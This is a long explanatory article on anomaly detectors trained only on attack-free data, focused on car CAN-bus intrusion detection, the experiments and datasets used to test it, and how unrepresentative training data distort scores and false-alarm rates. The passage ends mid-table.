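# Anomaly detectors trained on normal data: what happens when the training data do not represent the data being monitored

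## How a detector learns what is normal

Anomaly detection is the search for observations that deviate considerably from what is normal for a system. Banks apply it to card payments, factories to photographs of their products, and security teams to network traffic. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) dates the first formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the 19th century.

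Many monitors learn only from ambient data, which are recordings of a system in ordinary use with no known attack or fault in them. Such a monitor, called a distance-from-normal detector, uses these data to build a model of normal behaviour. It then gives each new observation an anomaly score, which measures how far the observation lies from the model, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Nothing in its training describes an attack, so the value of its alarms depends on the ambient data and on how closely later normal behaviour resembles them.

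### Why the training data contain no attacks

An alternative, training a classifier on labelled examples of both normal and malicious behaviour, is seldom practical. Ruff and colleagues explain that anomalies are rare, most datasets don't label them, and they vary so much that known anomalies are a poor guide to new ones. Engineers can rarely produce them on purpose, since wrecking an industrial machine to record its failure is expensive. Labels also go out of date. *INSIGHT-HPC* (2026), which deals with large computing clusters, notes that new hardware and workloads can bring new anomaly patterns.

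In security, attackers also change their methods deliberately. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World* that training only on normal data lets a detector find unforeseen threats such as zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws the defenders do not yet know about. The detector needs no description of an attack, as long as the attack differs enough from normal behaviour.

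Ruff and colleagues report that training on even a few labelled anomalies can improve detection significantly. Lee, Gottschlich and colleagues (2018) compared Greenhouse, a detector that learns from normal data alone, with LSTM-AD, an earlier detector that needs anomalous samples in training. On a series of New York taxi data, Greenhouse found 58% of the anomalies and LSTM-AD found 82%, and about a quarter of each detector's alarms were correct. However, Greenhouse had only about 55% as much training data as LSTM-AD, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training without anomalies.

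The literature has no settled name for this kind of training. Ruff and colleagues call it unsupervised. *PaAno* (2026), on time series, calls it semi-supervised, a usage that Ruff and colleagues find confusing because they reserve the term for training sets that mix unlabelled data with some labelled examples. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) objects to "unsupervised" on the grounds that knowing all the training data are normal is already a form of supervision. Methods that draw a boundary around the one available class are called one-class classification. Han and colleagues and Lee and colleagues use the term "zero-positive", where a positive is an anomaly.

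### From recording to alarm

The electronic control units in a car exchange messages over a shared network, the controller area network (CAN) bus, which lacks encryption and authentication. In *CANet*, Hanselmann, Dormann and colleagues (2019) built a neural network to detect manipulated messages on this bus.

The initial data were about 13 hours of recordings from a test vehicle during normal driving, excluding engine starts and shutdowns. A capture is one continuous recording made on one occasion under one set of conditions. Ambient data may consist of one capture or many.

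The next step turns the recordings into features, the numbers that represent an observation. Hanselmann and colleagues took 20 signals from 13 types of message and scaled each to lie between 0 and 1. Ruff and colleagues recommend scaling for any method that computes distances, because otherwise a feature with a wide range dominates the result. In computer networks, a feature may summarise all the traffic between one source and one destination. For images, the features are often the internal values of a neural network already trained for another purpose.

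Hanselmann and colleagues then set aside half an hour of recordings for testing and trained the network on most of the rest. This larger part is the reference data, the ambient data from which the scoring function is learned. They kept the remaining small portion, the calibration data, out of training and used it to choose the threshold. For each signal, they scored the calibration data and, without using any attacks, set the threshold at the 99.99th percentile, which only one score in 10,000 exceeds.

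In use, the detector scores the signals in each new message and raises an alarm if the score for any of the 20 signals exceeds that signal's threshold. A threshold's nominal false-positive rate is the share of normal observations it is meant to flag, here 0.01% for each signal. Across 20 signals, the combined nominal rate can reach 0.2%, and Hanselmann and colleagues warn that false alarms increase in this way as the number of signals grows.

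Detectors differ in how strictly they separate reference data from calibration data. The nearest-neighbour detector in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) uses one dataset for both, scoring the reference observations against one another and setting the threshold from those scores. Lee and colleagues split the normal data into three parts. They use one to train a model that predicts the next values of a series, another to estimate the usual distribution of its prediction errors, and the third to set the threshold.

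The case for separation is that fitting adapts the scoring function to the reference data, which may therefore score lower than equally normal data from elsewhere. Calibration data and new data both meet a scoring function that is already fixed, so their scores are comparable, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, point out. The price is that fewer observations remain for the fit. (Their own term "reference sample" covers both parts together.)

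### What "far" means

Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as an observation in a region where the probability density of normal behaviour is low. That density is rarely known, and estimating all of it takes a lot of data, so many detectors use a simpler substitute. In the formulas below, x is the list of features of a new observation and s(x) is its score, with higher scores meaning more anomalous. Some works, including *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021), give anomalies low scores instead; changing the sign converts one convention into the other.

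The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an observation lies from the average. In its squared form it is

s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the reference data and C their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. "Far" here means many standard deviations from the mean, after allowing for correlations. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the same quantity as a sum over perpendicular directions, in which each squared deviation is divided by the variance in that direction. A deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score where the variance is 1, and 25 where the variance is 0.01. Small departures therefore count heavily in directions where the reference data hardly vary. The score amounts to fitting a single Gaussian distribution, so the region it treats as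 normal is an ellipsoid around one centre.

Nearest-neighbour scores dispense with the centre. The algorithm computes the distance from x to every reference observation, sorts the distances and takes the k-th smallest:

s(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖,

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference observation and k is a number the user picks. "Far" means that few recorded observations lie nearby. Suppose the reference data for a car form two clusters, one from idling and one from motorway driving. A point halfway between them may lie close to the overall mean and get a low Mahalanobis distance, while its nearest neighbours are a long way off. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) applies this score to the internal representations of a neural network, typically with a threshold that lets about 95% of normal data pass.

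A one-class boundary replaces the description of the data with a line around them. In support vector data description, the boundary is the smallest sphere that holds most of the reference data. The algorithm finds the centre c and the radius R that minimise

R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where n is the number of reference observations and each ξᵢ measures how far observation i sticks out of the sphere. The score is s(x) = ‖x − c‖² − R², and "far" means outside the sphere, where the score is positive. The setting ν caps the share of reference observations outside, so it works as a rough target for the false-positive rate. A sphere is a crude shape, and in practice the algorithm usually draws it after a transformation of the features (a kernel or a neural network), so that the boundary in the original features can bend. The one-class support vector machine separates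 the transformed data from the origin with a flat surface instead. With the commonly used Gaussian kernel the two methods are equivalent.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an observation into a short code and then tries to restore it. With E for the compression and D for the restoration, the score is the reconstruction error:

s(x) = ‖x − D(E(x))‖².

Training minimises the reconstruction error on the reference data. The code is too short to hold a full copy of each input, so the network has to use regularities in those data. An input x is "far" from normal if it breaks these regularities and is reconstructed inaccurately. CANet uses this score, and its network reconstructs each signal from the recent state of all the other signals as well as its own. An ordinary speed reading can therefore produce a large error if it does not fit the signals that normally move with it.

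Compression is possible at all because of what Ruff and colleagues call the manifold assumption: normal data with many features lie close to a surface of far fewer dimensions, possibly a curved one. Some detectors learn the surface and measure the distance to it. Tyree, Bridges and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Shape of CAN Data for In-Vehicle Intrusion Detection*, did so with a diffusion map, in a detector they tried out on a car under attack. The method gives every pair of ambient observations a weight, exp(−γ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²), which is large for close pairs, and treats the weights as the odds of jumping from one observation to the other. Observations that many short jumps connect end up close together on a map Ψ, whose few coordinates come from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of jump probabilities. The score is

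s(x) = ‖Ψ(x) − Ψ(S)‖,

the distance on the map between the new observation and the set S of ambient observations. "Far" means off the surface that ordinary driving traces out. An autoencoder measures a related gap, but in the original features, after the restoration.

### Error rates

At a given threshold, a detector's false-positive rate is the share of normal observations it flags, and its detection rate, or recall, is the share of attacks or faults it flags. The table applies two thresholds to nine invented scores, five from normal observations and four from attacks.

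| Observation | Score | Threshold 5.5 | Threshold 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | no alarm | no alarm |
| Normal | 2 | no alarm | no alarm |
| Normal | 3 | no alarm | no alarm |
| Attack | 4 | missed | detected |
| Normal | 5 | no alarm | false alarm |
| Attack | 6 | detected | detected |
| Normal | 8 | false alarm | false alarm |
| Attack | 9 | detected | detected |
| Attack | 10 | detected | detected |

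At a threshold of 5.5, the detector flags one in five normal observations (a false-positive rate of 20%) and three of the four attacks (a detection rate of 75%). Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches the remaining attack but doubles the false-positive rate to 40%.

The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks* (Özdemir, İşyapar and colleagues, 2024) gives the correct formula for the rate, false positives divided by all normal observations, but its verbal definition better fits the share of alarms that are false. In the table the two are close, 20% and 25% at the higher threshold, but they differ greatly when attacks are rare. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% that examines a million normal messages and ten attacks will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 99% of its alarms are false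 even if it catches every attack.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a score's performance without depending on a single threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal observation. In the table, the attack scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of one attack and one normal observation, so the AUROC is 0.85. A score that does not distinguish anomalies from normal observations has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 means that normal observations tend to score higher than anomalies.

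The choice of score can greatly affect how well a detector performs. Ruff and colleagues trained nine detectors on photographs of intact industrial products, tested them on defective ones, and found that no score was best for every product. On zippers, a single Gaussian (the model behind the Mahalanobis distance) reached an AUROC of 0.50, an autoencoder 0.35 and a one-class neural network 0.92. The same autoencoder design reached 0.95 on bottles.

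### The assumption behind the score and the threshold

All these detectors rest on the assumption that new normal observations come from the same distribution as the ambient data. The ambient data should therefore cover the same range of behaviour in the same proportions. If a car spends a tenth of its time in reverse, a tenth of the recorded data should come from driving in reverse. Representativeness is the degree to which ambient data match later normal behaviour in both range and proportions.

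The anomaly score relies on the assumption that the reference data represent the data being monitored, because the reference data determine how the score is calculated. Depending on the method, they fix the mean and covariance, the set of possible neighbours, the boundary, or the regularities that an autoencoder can reproduce. They can also affect which features are used. Tyree and colleagues, for example, discarded every signal that kept a single value throughout the ambient data. If the assumption holds, new normal observations fall in the same range as the reference data and receive similarly low scores.

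The calibration data, which are used to turn scores into decisions, are also assumed to represent the data being monitored. A threshold at the 99th percentile of the calibration scores has a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. The realised rate, the share of normal observations that the detector flags in use, will be close to 1% if new normal scores are distributed like the calibration scores and the calibration sample is large enough.

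These two roles are logically separate, as Hennhöfer and colleagues show for conformal p-values, which rank a new score among the calibration scores. Their bound on false alarms holds even for a poor score, provided that calibration observations and new normal ones are exchangeable, meaning that they could swap places without changing their joint distribution. A detector that assigned scores at random, with its threshold at the 95th percentile of the calibration scores, would flag about 5% of normal observations, as intended, but also only about 5% of attacks. The quality of the score determines how many attacks the detector finds, and the calibration data determine whether the false-positive rate matches the intended rate.

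In practice, the same recordings often supply both the data that train the detector and the data that set its threshold. Hanselmann and colleagues took their calibration data from the training recordings of the same test vehicle, so neither the score nor the threshold accounted for driving conditions missing from those recordings.

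## A car experiment in which attack traffic looked more normal than ordinary driving

In 2018, Tyree and colleagues tested a distance-from-normal detector on a car while injecting false messages into the car's network. The anomaly score should have risen during the injections, but it often fell. They suspected that the ambient data used to train the detector did not represent the driving in the test. They may well be right, but the experiment does not rule out several other explanations.

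### Messages on the CAN bus

A CAN bus is a broadcast network, so every electronic control unit on it receives every message. Each message has an 11-bit identifier (ID) and a data field of up to eight bytes, but nothing that identifies the sender. The ID labels the contents and sets the message's priority. If several units start to transmit at once, each sends its ID bit by bit, a 0 overwrites a 1, and the unit with the lowest ID continues while the others wait.

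Each ID normally belongs to one unit, which sends it at a fixed interval. *Addressing the Lack of Comparability & Testing in CAN Intrusion Detection Research* (Verma, Iannacone and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a unit that broadcasts engine speed, vehicle speed and the odometer reading together every 0.05 seconds. Each of these quantities is called a signal. Manufacturers keep secret which bits encode which signal, and the encoding varies between models. Anyone with access to the car's diagnostic port can still record the traffic and inject messages into it without knowing what most of it means. Researchers like detectors that learn from ambient data partly because these detectors don't need the signals to be decoded.

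Attacks on the bus fall into three groups. In a fabrication attack, the attacker adds false messages while the legitimate unit keeps sending true ones. In a suspension attack, the attacker silences a unit. In a masquerade attack, the attacker silences a unit and sends false values under its ID at the usual rate, so the timing looks normal and only the values can reveal the attack.

### How the two detectors work

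Tyree and colleagues padded every data field to eight bytes and split it into four byte pairs, reading each pair as a number from 0 to 65,535. Cars often use more than 100 IDs, which gives over 400 byte pairs. For the ambient data, a driver tried to follow one set speed profile forwards and another in reverse. Together, these drives covered standing in park, accelerating, holding a speed, braking and reversing. The researchers discarded the byte pairs that stayed constant, which left about 70.

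They then sorted these byte pairs into groups. They stretched each series to a common length, computed the correlation between every two series, and applied spectral co-clustering, which reorders the rows and columns of the correlation matrix so that series with similar correlations are adjacent. To learn which group matched which driving state, they added an artificial series for each state, such as a curve of measured speed, and checked which group it joined. They used only the "Speed" group in the rest of the work.

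For this group they built their diffusion map, Ψ. Its matrix of jump probabilities has a row and a column for every ambient observation. Here that meant roughly 100,000 of each, or ten billion entries, far too many to recompute whenever a message arrives. The Nyström method avoids this by picking a small sample of observations, here 1,000, as landmarks. It approximates the full matrix of weights K by

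K ≈ A B Aᵀ,

where A holds the weights between all observations and the landmarks, and B is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix of weights among the landmarks. The approximation works well if the speed-related signals have far fewer than 1,000 independent ways to vary, which Tyree and colleagues thought likely. It let them place new observations on the map as fast as the messages came in.

Two detectors use the map. The distance detector raises an alarm if a new observation's distance from the ambient data on the map exceeds a threshold, K₁. It is meant for false values that disagree with the car's other signals. The jump detector compares two consecutive observations and raises an alarm if

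‖Ψ(x(tᵢ₊₁)) − Ψ(x(tᵢ))‖ > K₂.

It is meant to catch an attacker who falsifies all the related signals together, for instance by replaying an old recording. Every combination of values is then valid, but the car appears to change state abruptly. Tyree and colleagues proposed no method for setting either threshold.

### The 70-second test

For the test, the car drove at constant speed on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The researchers used the diagnostic port to inject altered values at high frequency for byte pairs that correlate strongly with speed. The alterations were large enough to make the car's systems malfunction but too small to shut the car down. The recording lasts 70 seconds, with injections at roughly 10–20, 30–40 and 50–60 seconds.

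These times come from the text of the paper, but the caption of the results figure gives 10–20, 20–30 and 30–40 seconds and mentions only one byte pair. The text is more reliable, because Tyree and colleagues also say that a stealthier version of the attack would produce six separate plateaus in the jump score, one for each start and stop. Six starts and stops require pauses between the three injections, since back-to-back injections would merge into one.

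The distance to the ambient map was often lower during the injections than outside them, which is the wrong direction for detecting an attack. Tyree and colleagues published the curve without an AUROC or any error rates, so the size of the reversal is unknown. The jump score rose clearly during the injections, and a wide range of thresholds would have detected them.

The attack was easy for the jump detector to catch, however, because the legitimate units kept transmitting. True and false values alternated on the bus, so the car's position on the map swung back and forth. Verma and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the 2018 test, later criticised the habit of proposing detectors for subtle attacks and then testing them on very noisy ones. They named the 2018 study as an example of their own insufficient evaluation.

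### Why the distance might have fallen

An invented example shows how unrepresentative ambient data could produce the result. Suppose that the map has a single dimension and that all the ambient observations lie at 0. Normal driving on the dynamometer lies at 5 because the conditions differ. An injection that moves the reading from 5 to 2 brings it closer to the ambient data, so the attack looks more normal than the driving it disturbs. Tyree and colleagues conjectured that this kind of mismatch explains their result. They describe the speed profiles of the ambient drives but not where the drives took place, so it isn't clear whether those drives were also on a dynamometer.

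Another possible explanation is the Nyström approximation, which places a new observation at a weighted average of the positions of known ones. The weights shrink very fast with distance, and the kernel bandwidth is the distance over which they stay appreciable. According to *Landmark Diffusion Maps (L-dMaps)* (2017), the placement is accurate for new points within about one bandwidth of the surface and poor beyond it. In *Diffusion Nets* (2015), Mishne, Shaham and colleagues explain that a point very far from all the training data lands on the map position of its nearest training neighbour, or at the origin if the computer rounds all its weights to zero.

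If the weight is exp(−d²) and an attack reading lies at distance 10 from one reference observation and 11 from another, the weights are e⁻¹⁰⁰ and e⁻¹²¹. The first is more than a billion times larger, so after normalisation the nearer observation gets almost all the weight. The attack reading then lands almost on top of that observation and gets a distance close to zero. A normal reading just off the surface could easily score higher. This failure would make extreme attacks look normal even if the ambient data were representative. Whether it happened in the car depends on how far the injected values lay from the 1,000 landmarks, which Tyree and colleagues do not report.

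The choice of the "Speed" group may also have mattered, because the injected byte pairs all correlated with speed. If the false values moved together, they may have formed a combination that the car does produce at some other speed, which the distance detector cannot be expected to catch. The false speed would then contradict signals such as those from the pedals or brakes, but the map left out any signals in other groups. This would explain why the distance did not rise, though not why it fell.

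Finally, this was one test of one car. The recording contains thousands of messages, but neighbouring messages are nearly identical, so the comparison rests on little more than three stretches with injections and four without. Chance alone would give the three attack stretches the three lowest average distances once in 35 times, and the reported result, that distances were "often lower" during attacks, is weaker evidence than that ordering would be.

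### The missing control

A new attack-free capture, made on the same dynamometer at the same speed, would settle much of this. Researchers would need to compare its scores with those of ambient driving data not used to build the map, since a detector may give its own reference data unusually low scores.

If the fresh capture scored well above the held-out ambient driving, the test conditions would be raising the distance, and the conjecture about the ambient data would hold. If the two scored alike, the high distances recorded between injections would have to come from something peculiar to the attack recording. One possible cause is that the car had just malfunctioned and may not have recovered within ten seconds. The low scores during the injections could be checked separately by measuring how far the injected observations lie from their nearest landmarks before the map transforms them.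 A large distance there and a small one on the map would suggest that the approximation caused the low scores.

Four years later, Moriano, Bridges and Iannacone (2022), from the same laboratory, came closest to such a control in *Detecting CAN Masquerade Attacks with Signal Clustering Similarity*, which analyzed whole recordings. They grouped the signals in each recording into a tree by correlation, measured how similar the trees of different recordings were, and used a statistical test at the 5% level to decide whether a recording differed from the attack-free ones. They trained on nine of the 12 attack-free recordings and scored the other three, repeating this for all 220 possible splits.

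The method flagged 13.64% of the held-out attack-free captures, or 90 of 660 trials. Differences in driving conditions may not explain all of the excess over 5%, because the test assumes independent measurements and the similarity scores are not independent, since each capture enters many of them. The highest false-positive rate, 27%, was for a dynamometer recording of harmless but unusual activity. In a preliminary analysis, a dynamometer recording of reversing was the only attack-free capture that grouped with most of the attacks. Both recordings were made on the dynamometer, as were the attacks, so what the driver was doing evidently mattered as well as where the car was.

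### Comparing a capture with itself

The jump detector sidesteps part of the problem because both of the observations it compares come from the same recording. Suppose that the new conditions shift every position on the map by the same amount b, so that the car appears at m(t) + b instead of m(t). The jump is then

[m(tᵢ₊₁) + b] − [m(tᵢ) + b] = m(tᵢ₊₁) − m(tᵢ),

and b cancels. In the one-dimensional example above, the injection that lowered the distance from 5 to 2 also produced a jump of 3 when it started and another when it stopped. With true and false messages alternating, there is a jump at nearly every change between them.

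Only a constant offset cancels exactly. If the new conditions make the signals move faster or more roughly, normal jumps grow too. The map is also curved, so a constant difference in the raw signals may not stay constant on the map. Someone still has to choose K₂ based on the usual size of jumps, presumably in ambient data.

The drawback is that the detector responds only to change. If K₂ is 1 and an attacker moves the position by 0.1 with each message, 100 messages move it by 10 without raising an alarm. SynCAN, a public synthetic dataset that Hanselmann and colleagues released with their CANet detector, includes attacks of this kind, in which a false signal drifts slowly from the real value to a target. A steady masquerade attack would be detectable only when it started and stopped, as Tyree and colleagues expected. An attack already under way when monitoring begins might not be detected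 at all. Verma and colleagues recorded a car in this state, after an exploit that made it accelerate to a fixed speed whatever the driver did with the accelerator pedal. Their recordings contain no injected messages and do not include the start of the attack.

### Signals that the detector never sees

Neither detector could respond to changes in most of the byte pairs on the bus, because the researchers had dropped every pair that stayed constant in the ambient data. The score depends only on the remaining values, so two observations that differ only in a dropped pair have the same x, the same position on the map and the same score, even if the difference is dangerous.

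Some of those byte pairs were probably empty padding. Others could carry warning lights, door switches or the controls of a function that nobody used during the recordings. The detector cannot detect an attacker who tampers only with these byte pairs. Keeping the constant signals isn't a simple remedy. A rule that raises an alarm the first time one of them changes would catch the attacker, but it would also raise a false alarm when a driver first opened a door if the ambient data contained no open doors. Tyree and colleagues wrote that practical use would probably need more varied ambient data to reduce the number of unseen signals.

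The 2022 method of Moriano and colleagues and a later benchmark by a team at the same laboratory also discard constant signals before computing correlations. If the car never reversed during a training drive, both would discard a signal that reports only the reverse light and so could not detect an attack on it.

### How test data build in the mismatch, or hide it

The recordings from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee are available as the Real ORNL Automotive Dynamometer (ROAD) dataset. Verma and colleagues collected it from a single undisclosed car. It contains 12 ambient captures totalling about three hours and 33 attack captures totalling about 30 minutes. Ten of the ambient captures come from the dynamometer and two from the road, but the two road drives make up about 40% of the ambient time. For safety, the researchers carried out every attack on the dynamometer, a four-wheel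 rolling model (Hollifield, Verma and colleagues, *Real ORNL Automotive Dynamometer (ROAD) CAN Intrusion Dataset*).

If ROAD users train a detector on the road captures, they test it under different conditions, because the attack-free stretches of every attack capture were recorded on the dynamometer. Training on the dynamometer captures instead removes this difference, but the test then doesn't show how the same detector would behave on a road. Verma and colleagues warn that dynamometer data differ subtly from road data. ROAD also can't be used to test attacks on constant, irregular or very infrequent IDs, which are part of the blind spot described above. To protect the identity of the car, the researchers replaced all messages from these IDs with an identical filler message.

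Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024) tested four detectors on five types of masquerade attack in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Online IDS for Masquerade Attacks in CAN*, using one capture of about an hour of highway and street driving as the normal state. Each detector looks for changes in the correlations between signals within a sliding window. In 12 of the 20 combinations of detector and attack, the AUROC averaged over many window settings was below 0.5, which means attacked windows tended to get lower anomaly scores than normal ones.

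This resembles the 2018 result, but it is poor evidence that ambient data were the cause. One of the four detectors, Ganesan17, doesn't use the training capture when it scores a window, yet its average AUROC was below 0.5 for four of the five attacks. For the other three, the mismatch between road and dynamometer is one possible cause. Others include the short windows, which last from half a second to four seconds.

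Some of the reversals also rest on very little data. With four-second windows, the detector Moriano22 had an AUROC of 0.00 on the engine-coolant attack when successive windows started 3.8 seconds apart and 1.00 when they started 4 seconds apart. The only capture of this attack is 26 seconds long and yields about six such windows, only one or two of which overlap the attack. An AUROC of 0 or 1 here therefore means little more than that one window ranked last or first among six. The 2018 test was also short, at 70 seconds.

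Another popular dataset, Car-Hacking, has a more serious mismatch. It comes from the Hacking and Countermeasure Research Lab in South Korea and contains about 500 seconds of ambient driving in a Hyundai Sonata and four attack captures. Each attack capture lasts about 40 minutes or more and has 300 injections of three to five seconds. Verma and colleagues decoded the signals and found that the car was not being driven during the attacks. Traffic in the attack captures therefore differs from the ambient data even between injections, so they judged the dataset an unsuitable test.

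How the mismatch affects a detector's results depends on where the normal test examples come from. If they come from the ambient driving and the attack examples from the stationary car, a detector that only distinguished moving from stationary cars would reach a perfect AUROC without detecting any injected messages. If the normal examples come from the gaps between injections, a detector trained on driving may wrongly flag them as abnormal because the car is parked. Published scores on Car-Hacking are hard to interpret unless the researchers say which normal examples they used.

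### Five detectors on seven datasets

*CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, June 2026) examined how far results on one dataset carry over to others by running five detectors on seven public datasets under a common procedure. Three are designed to detect injected messages: AssocRules learns which vehicle states occur together, FlowNGram learns the usual order of IDs, and MBA-OCSVM fits a one-class boundary around traffic statistics. The other two, CANet and CANShield, are autoencoders that work on decoded signals. Not every detector suits every dataset, so the first three ran on six datasets and the autoencoders on three.

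The main results use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures the agreement between alarms and attacks. With TP and FP for true and false alarms, FN for missed attacks and TN for normal items correctly passed, it is

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)].

The table shows the score multiplied by 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100, and 0 means no better than chance. The table lists the three detectors of injected messages. The CIDv2 dataset has three rows because it covers two cars and a laboratory test bench.

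| Dataset | AssocRules | FlowNGram | MBA-OCSVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIDS | 0.00 | 0.00 | 77.59 |
| CIDv2, Opel Astra | 0.24 | 19.18 | 80.80 |
| CIDv2, test bench | 45.27 | 26.30 | 80.64 |
| CIDv2, Renault Clio | 88.43 | 22.02 | 85.34 |
| Car-Hacking | 97.90 | 46.94 | 96.28 |
| CrySyS | 96.69 | 89.08 | 94.43 |
| DAGA | 56.24 | 99.58 | 10.05 |
| ROAD | 26.96 | 11.61 | 93.28 |

MBA-OCSVM leads in four rows, AssocRules in three and FlowNGram in one. FlowNGram is almost perfect on DAGA, the dataset its inventors first tested it on, and weak on most of the others. MBA-OCSVM drops from 96.28 on Car-Hacking to 10.05 on DAGA. The autoencoders' scores also vary widely. CANet, for example, has an MCC of 85.92 on SynCAN, 26.96 on CrySyS and 17.18 on ROAD.

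Koltai and colleagues trained each detector afresh on attack-free traffic from the dataset concerned, and did not train a detector on one car and test it on another. These differences therefore do not measure the effect of unrepresentative ambient data. The datasets differ in their cars, attacks, amounts of data and quality of labels. In OTIDS, for example, Verma and colleagues found that some attacks seem to run through the whole recording, although they are documented as starting after about 250 seconds.

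CIDv2 allows a cleaner comparison because it contains the same attacks on both cars. AssocRules was useless on the Opel but good on the Renault, which suggests that what a car's normal traffic is like affects how well a detector works, even if the training data come from the same car.

MBA-OCSVM's MCC on DAGA is only 10.05, but its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, is 97.82%. Both scores are possible only if nearly everything in the test was an attack. The published F1 and the average of the detection rates for attacks and normal traffic (56.59%) imply that attacks made up about 95% or more of the scored items and that the detector flagged over 80% of the few normal ones. Koltai and colleagues note that DAGA has hardly any attack-free windows at their chosen length of one second. A detector can therefore get an excellent F1 on DAGA by raising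 an alarm almost all the time.

For detectors that output a score, Koltai and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1. Finding it requires labelled attacks, which the operator of a detector trained only on ambient data does not have. The results therefore show what a score could achieve with an ideal threshold, but they do not show any damage that unrepresentative data would do to a threshold chosen in advance. In their 2024 benchmark, Moriano and colleagues also used attack data for tuning, searching for better settings for Moriano22 on the attack captures themselves. For the attack on the wheel-speed signals, this raised the AUROC from 0.15 to 0.84 at one window setting, but they did not confirm the gain on separate captures.

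In a supplementary experiment, Koltai and colleagues varied CANet's training settings and set its threshold at fixed quantiles of the scores, from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile. The F1 score never exceeded 6.4% on CrySyS or 8.8% on ROAD, compared with 30.83% and 15.57% in the main results. The gap suggests that the choice of threshold matters, though the two experiments may also differ in other ways that account for part of it.

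With the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, the false-positive rate on ROAD was about 22% in all three training configurations, against 0.3% to 1.5% on CrySyS. The nominal rate is 0.1% if the quantiles come from attack-free data, as in the original CANet. Even if each signal had its own threshold, as in the original, chance exceedances would produce a 22% rate only with more than 200 signals. Raising the threshold from the 95th to the 99.9th percentile lowered the rate by only about one to five percentage points, so much of the traffic labelled normal in the test captures apparently scored far above the data used to set the threshold. The high scores could be due to a difference in driving conditions, or to CANet's memory of recent messages, which can keep its score high for a while after an injection has ended.

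## How a change in normal behaviour changes the scores

In the car experiments, the driving conditions, the attacks and the detectors' settings all varied together, so the effect of unrepresentative ambient data is hard to isolate. Simple calculations can isolate this effect for a normality shift, which is a change in the distribution of normal behaviour between the ambient data and the data being monitored. The effect on a detector depends on the kind of shift and on which score the detector uses.

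### Kinds of change and the scores that react

After training, most detectors give the same observation the same score whatever the system is doing. A shift alters the scores by altering which observations arrive. For the squared Mahalanobis distance, one formula covers several kinds of change. If the mean of normal behaviour moves by δ and its covariance matrix changes from C to C′, the average score of normal observations becomes

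tr(C⁻¹C′) + δᵀC⁻¹δ,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Without a shift, the average equals the number of features.

A shift in the average, such as higher temperature readings in a hot summer, adds the second term. An autoencoder's score may change much less. If two temperatures rose and fell together in the reference data, the autoencoder can often reproduce a reading in which both are a degree higher, so the reconstruction error stays small.

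A wider spread increases the first term. If every standard deviation grows by half, the average score grows by a factor of 2.25. Nearest-neighbour distances also grow, because more observations fall at the edges of the reference data, where there are few recorded points.

Relations between signals can change while each signal on its own looks the same as before. Suppose two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 in the reference data, and the correlation then disappears. A detector that checks the features one at a time is unaffected. But the average squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 2 to 10.5, and a threshold on that distance meant to flag 1% of normal observations now flags about 35%. Autoencoders are also affected by this kind of change.

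When known activities occur in new proportions, the score of any given observation stays the same, but the false-positive rate can change. If activity j makes up a share wⱼ of normal behaviour and the detector flags a share αⱼ of it, the overall rate is Σ wⱼαⱼ. For example, if a car idles for 90% of the recordings and drives on a motorway for 10%, and the detector flags 0.5% of the idling and 5.5% of the motorway driving, the overall rate is 1%. If the proportions swap, the rate rises to 5%. Rare activities tend to have higher rates because they have few neighbours in the reference data and often lie far from the overall mean.

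The support of a distribution is the set of conditions or values that it can produce. A gap in support arises when a system does something harmless that the training data never contained. *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Normality Distribution Shift in Dynamic Graphs* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two groups of users who never contact each other during training. When two people from different groups become friends, the detector flags the new link. *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (2025) describes the same problem in online shops, where new products keep appearing, and reports that unseen classes of normal items sharply reduced performance on datasets from several domains. For tabular data, *When Normality Shifts* (2026) deliberately creates a gap by training only on the largest cluster of normal examples and keeping the other clusters for testing.

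Anomaly scores differ most in how they treat normal behaviour that lies outside the training data. A nearest-neighbour distance keeps growing as the new condition moves further from the training data. The score from a one-class boundary with a Gaussian kernel levels off, so a harmless new condition and a dangerous attack can get almost identical scores if both are far from the training data. An autoencoder's reconstruction error depends on how the network extrapolates, which the training data do little to determine.

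### A worked example

Suppose a sensor's ambient readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is the distance from zero, |x|, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds 2.576, which gives a nominal false-positive rate of 1%. In the first four rows of the table, an attack adds 3 to the reading. In the last row, ambient readings have moved to 3 and an attack lowers them to 1.

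| Change | Normal mean, SD | Attack mean, SD | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 1% | 66% | 0.97 |
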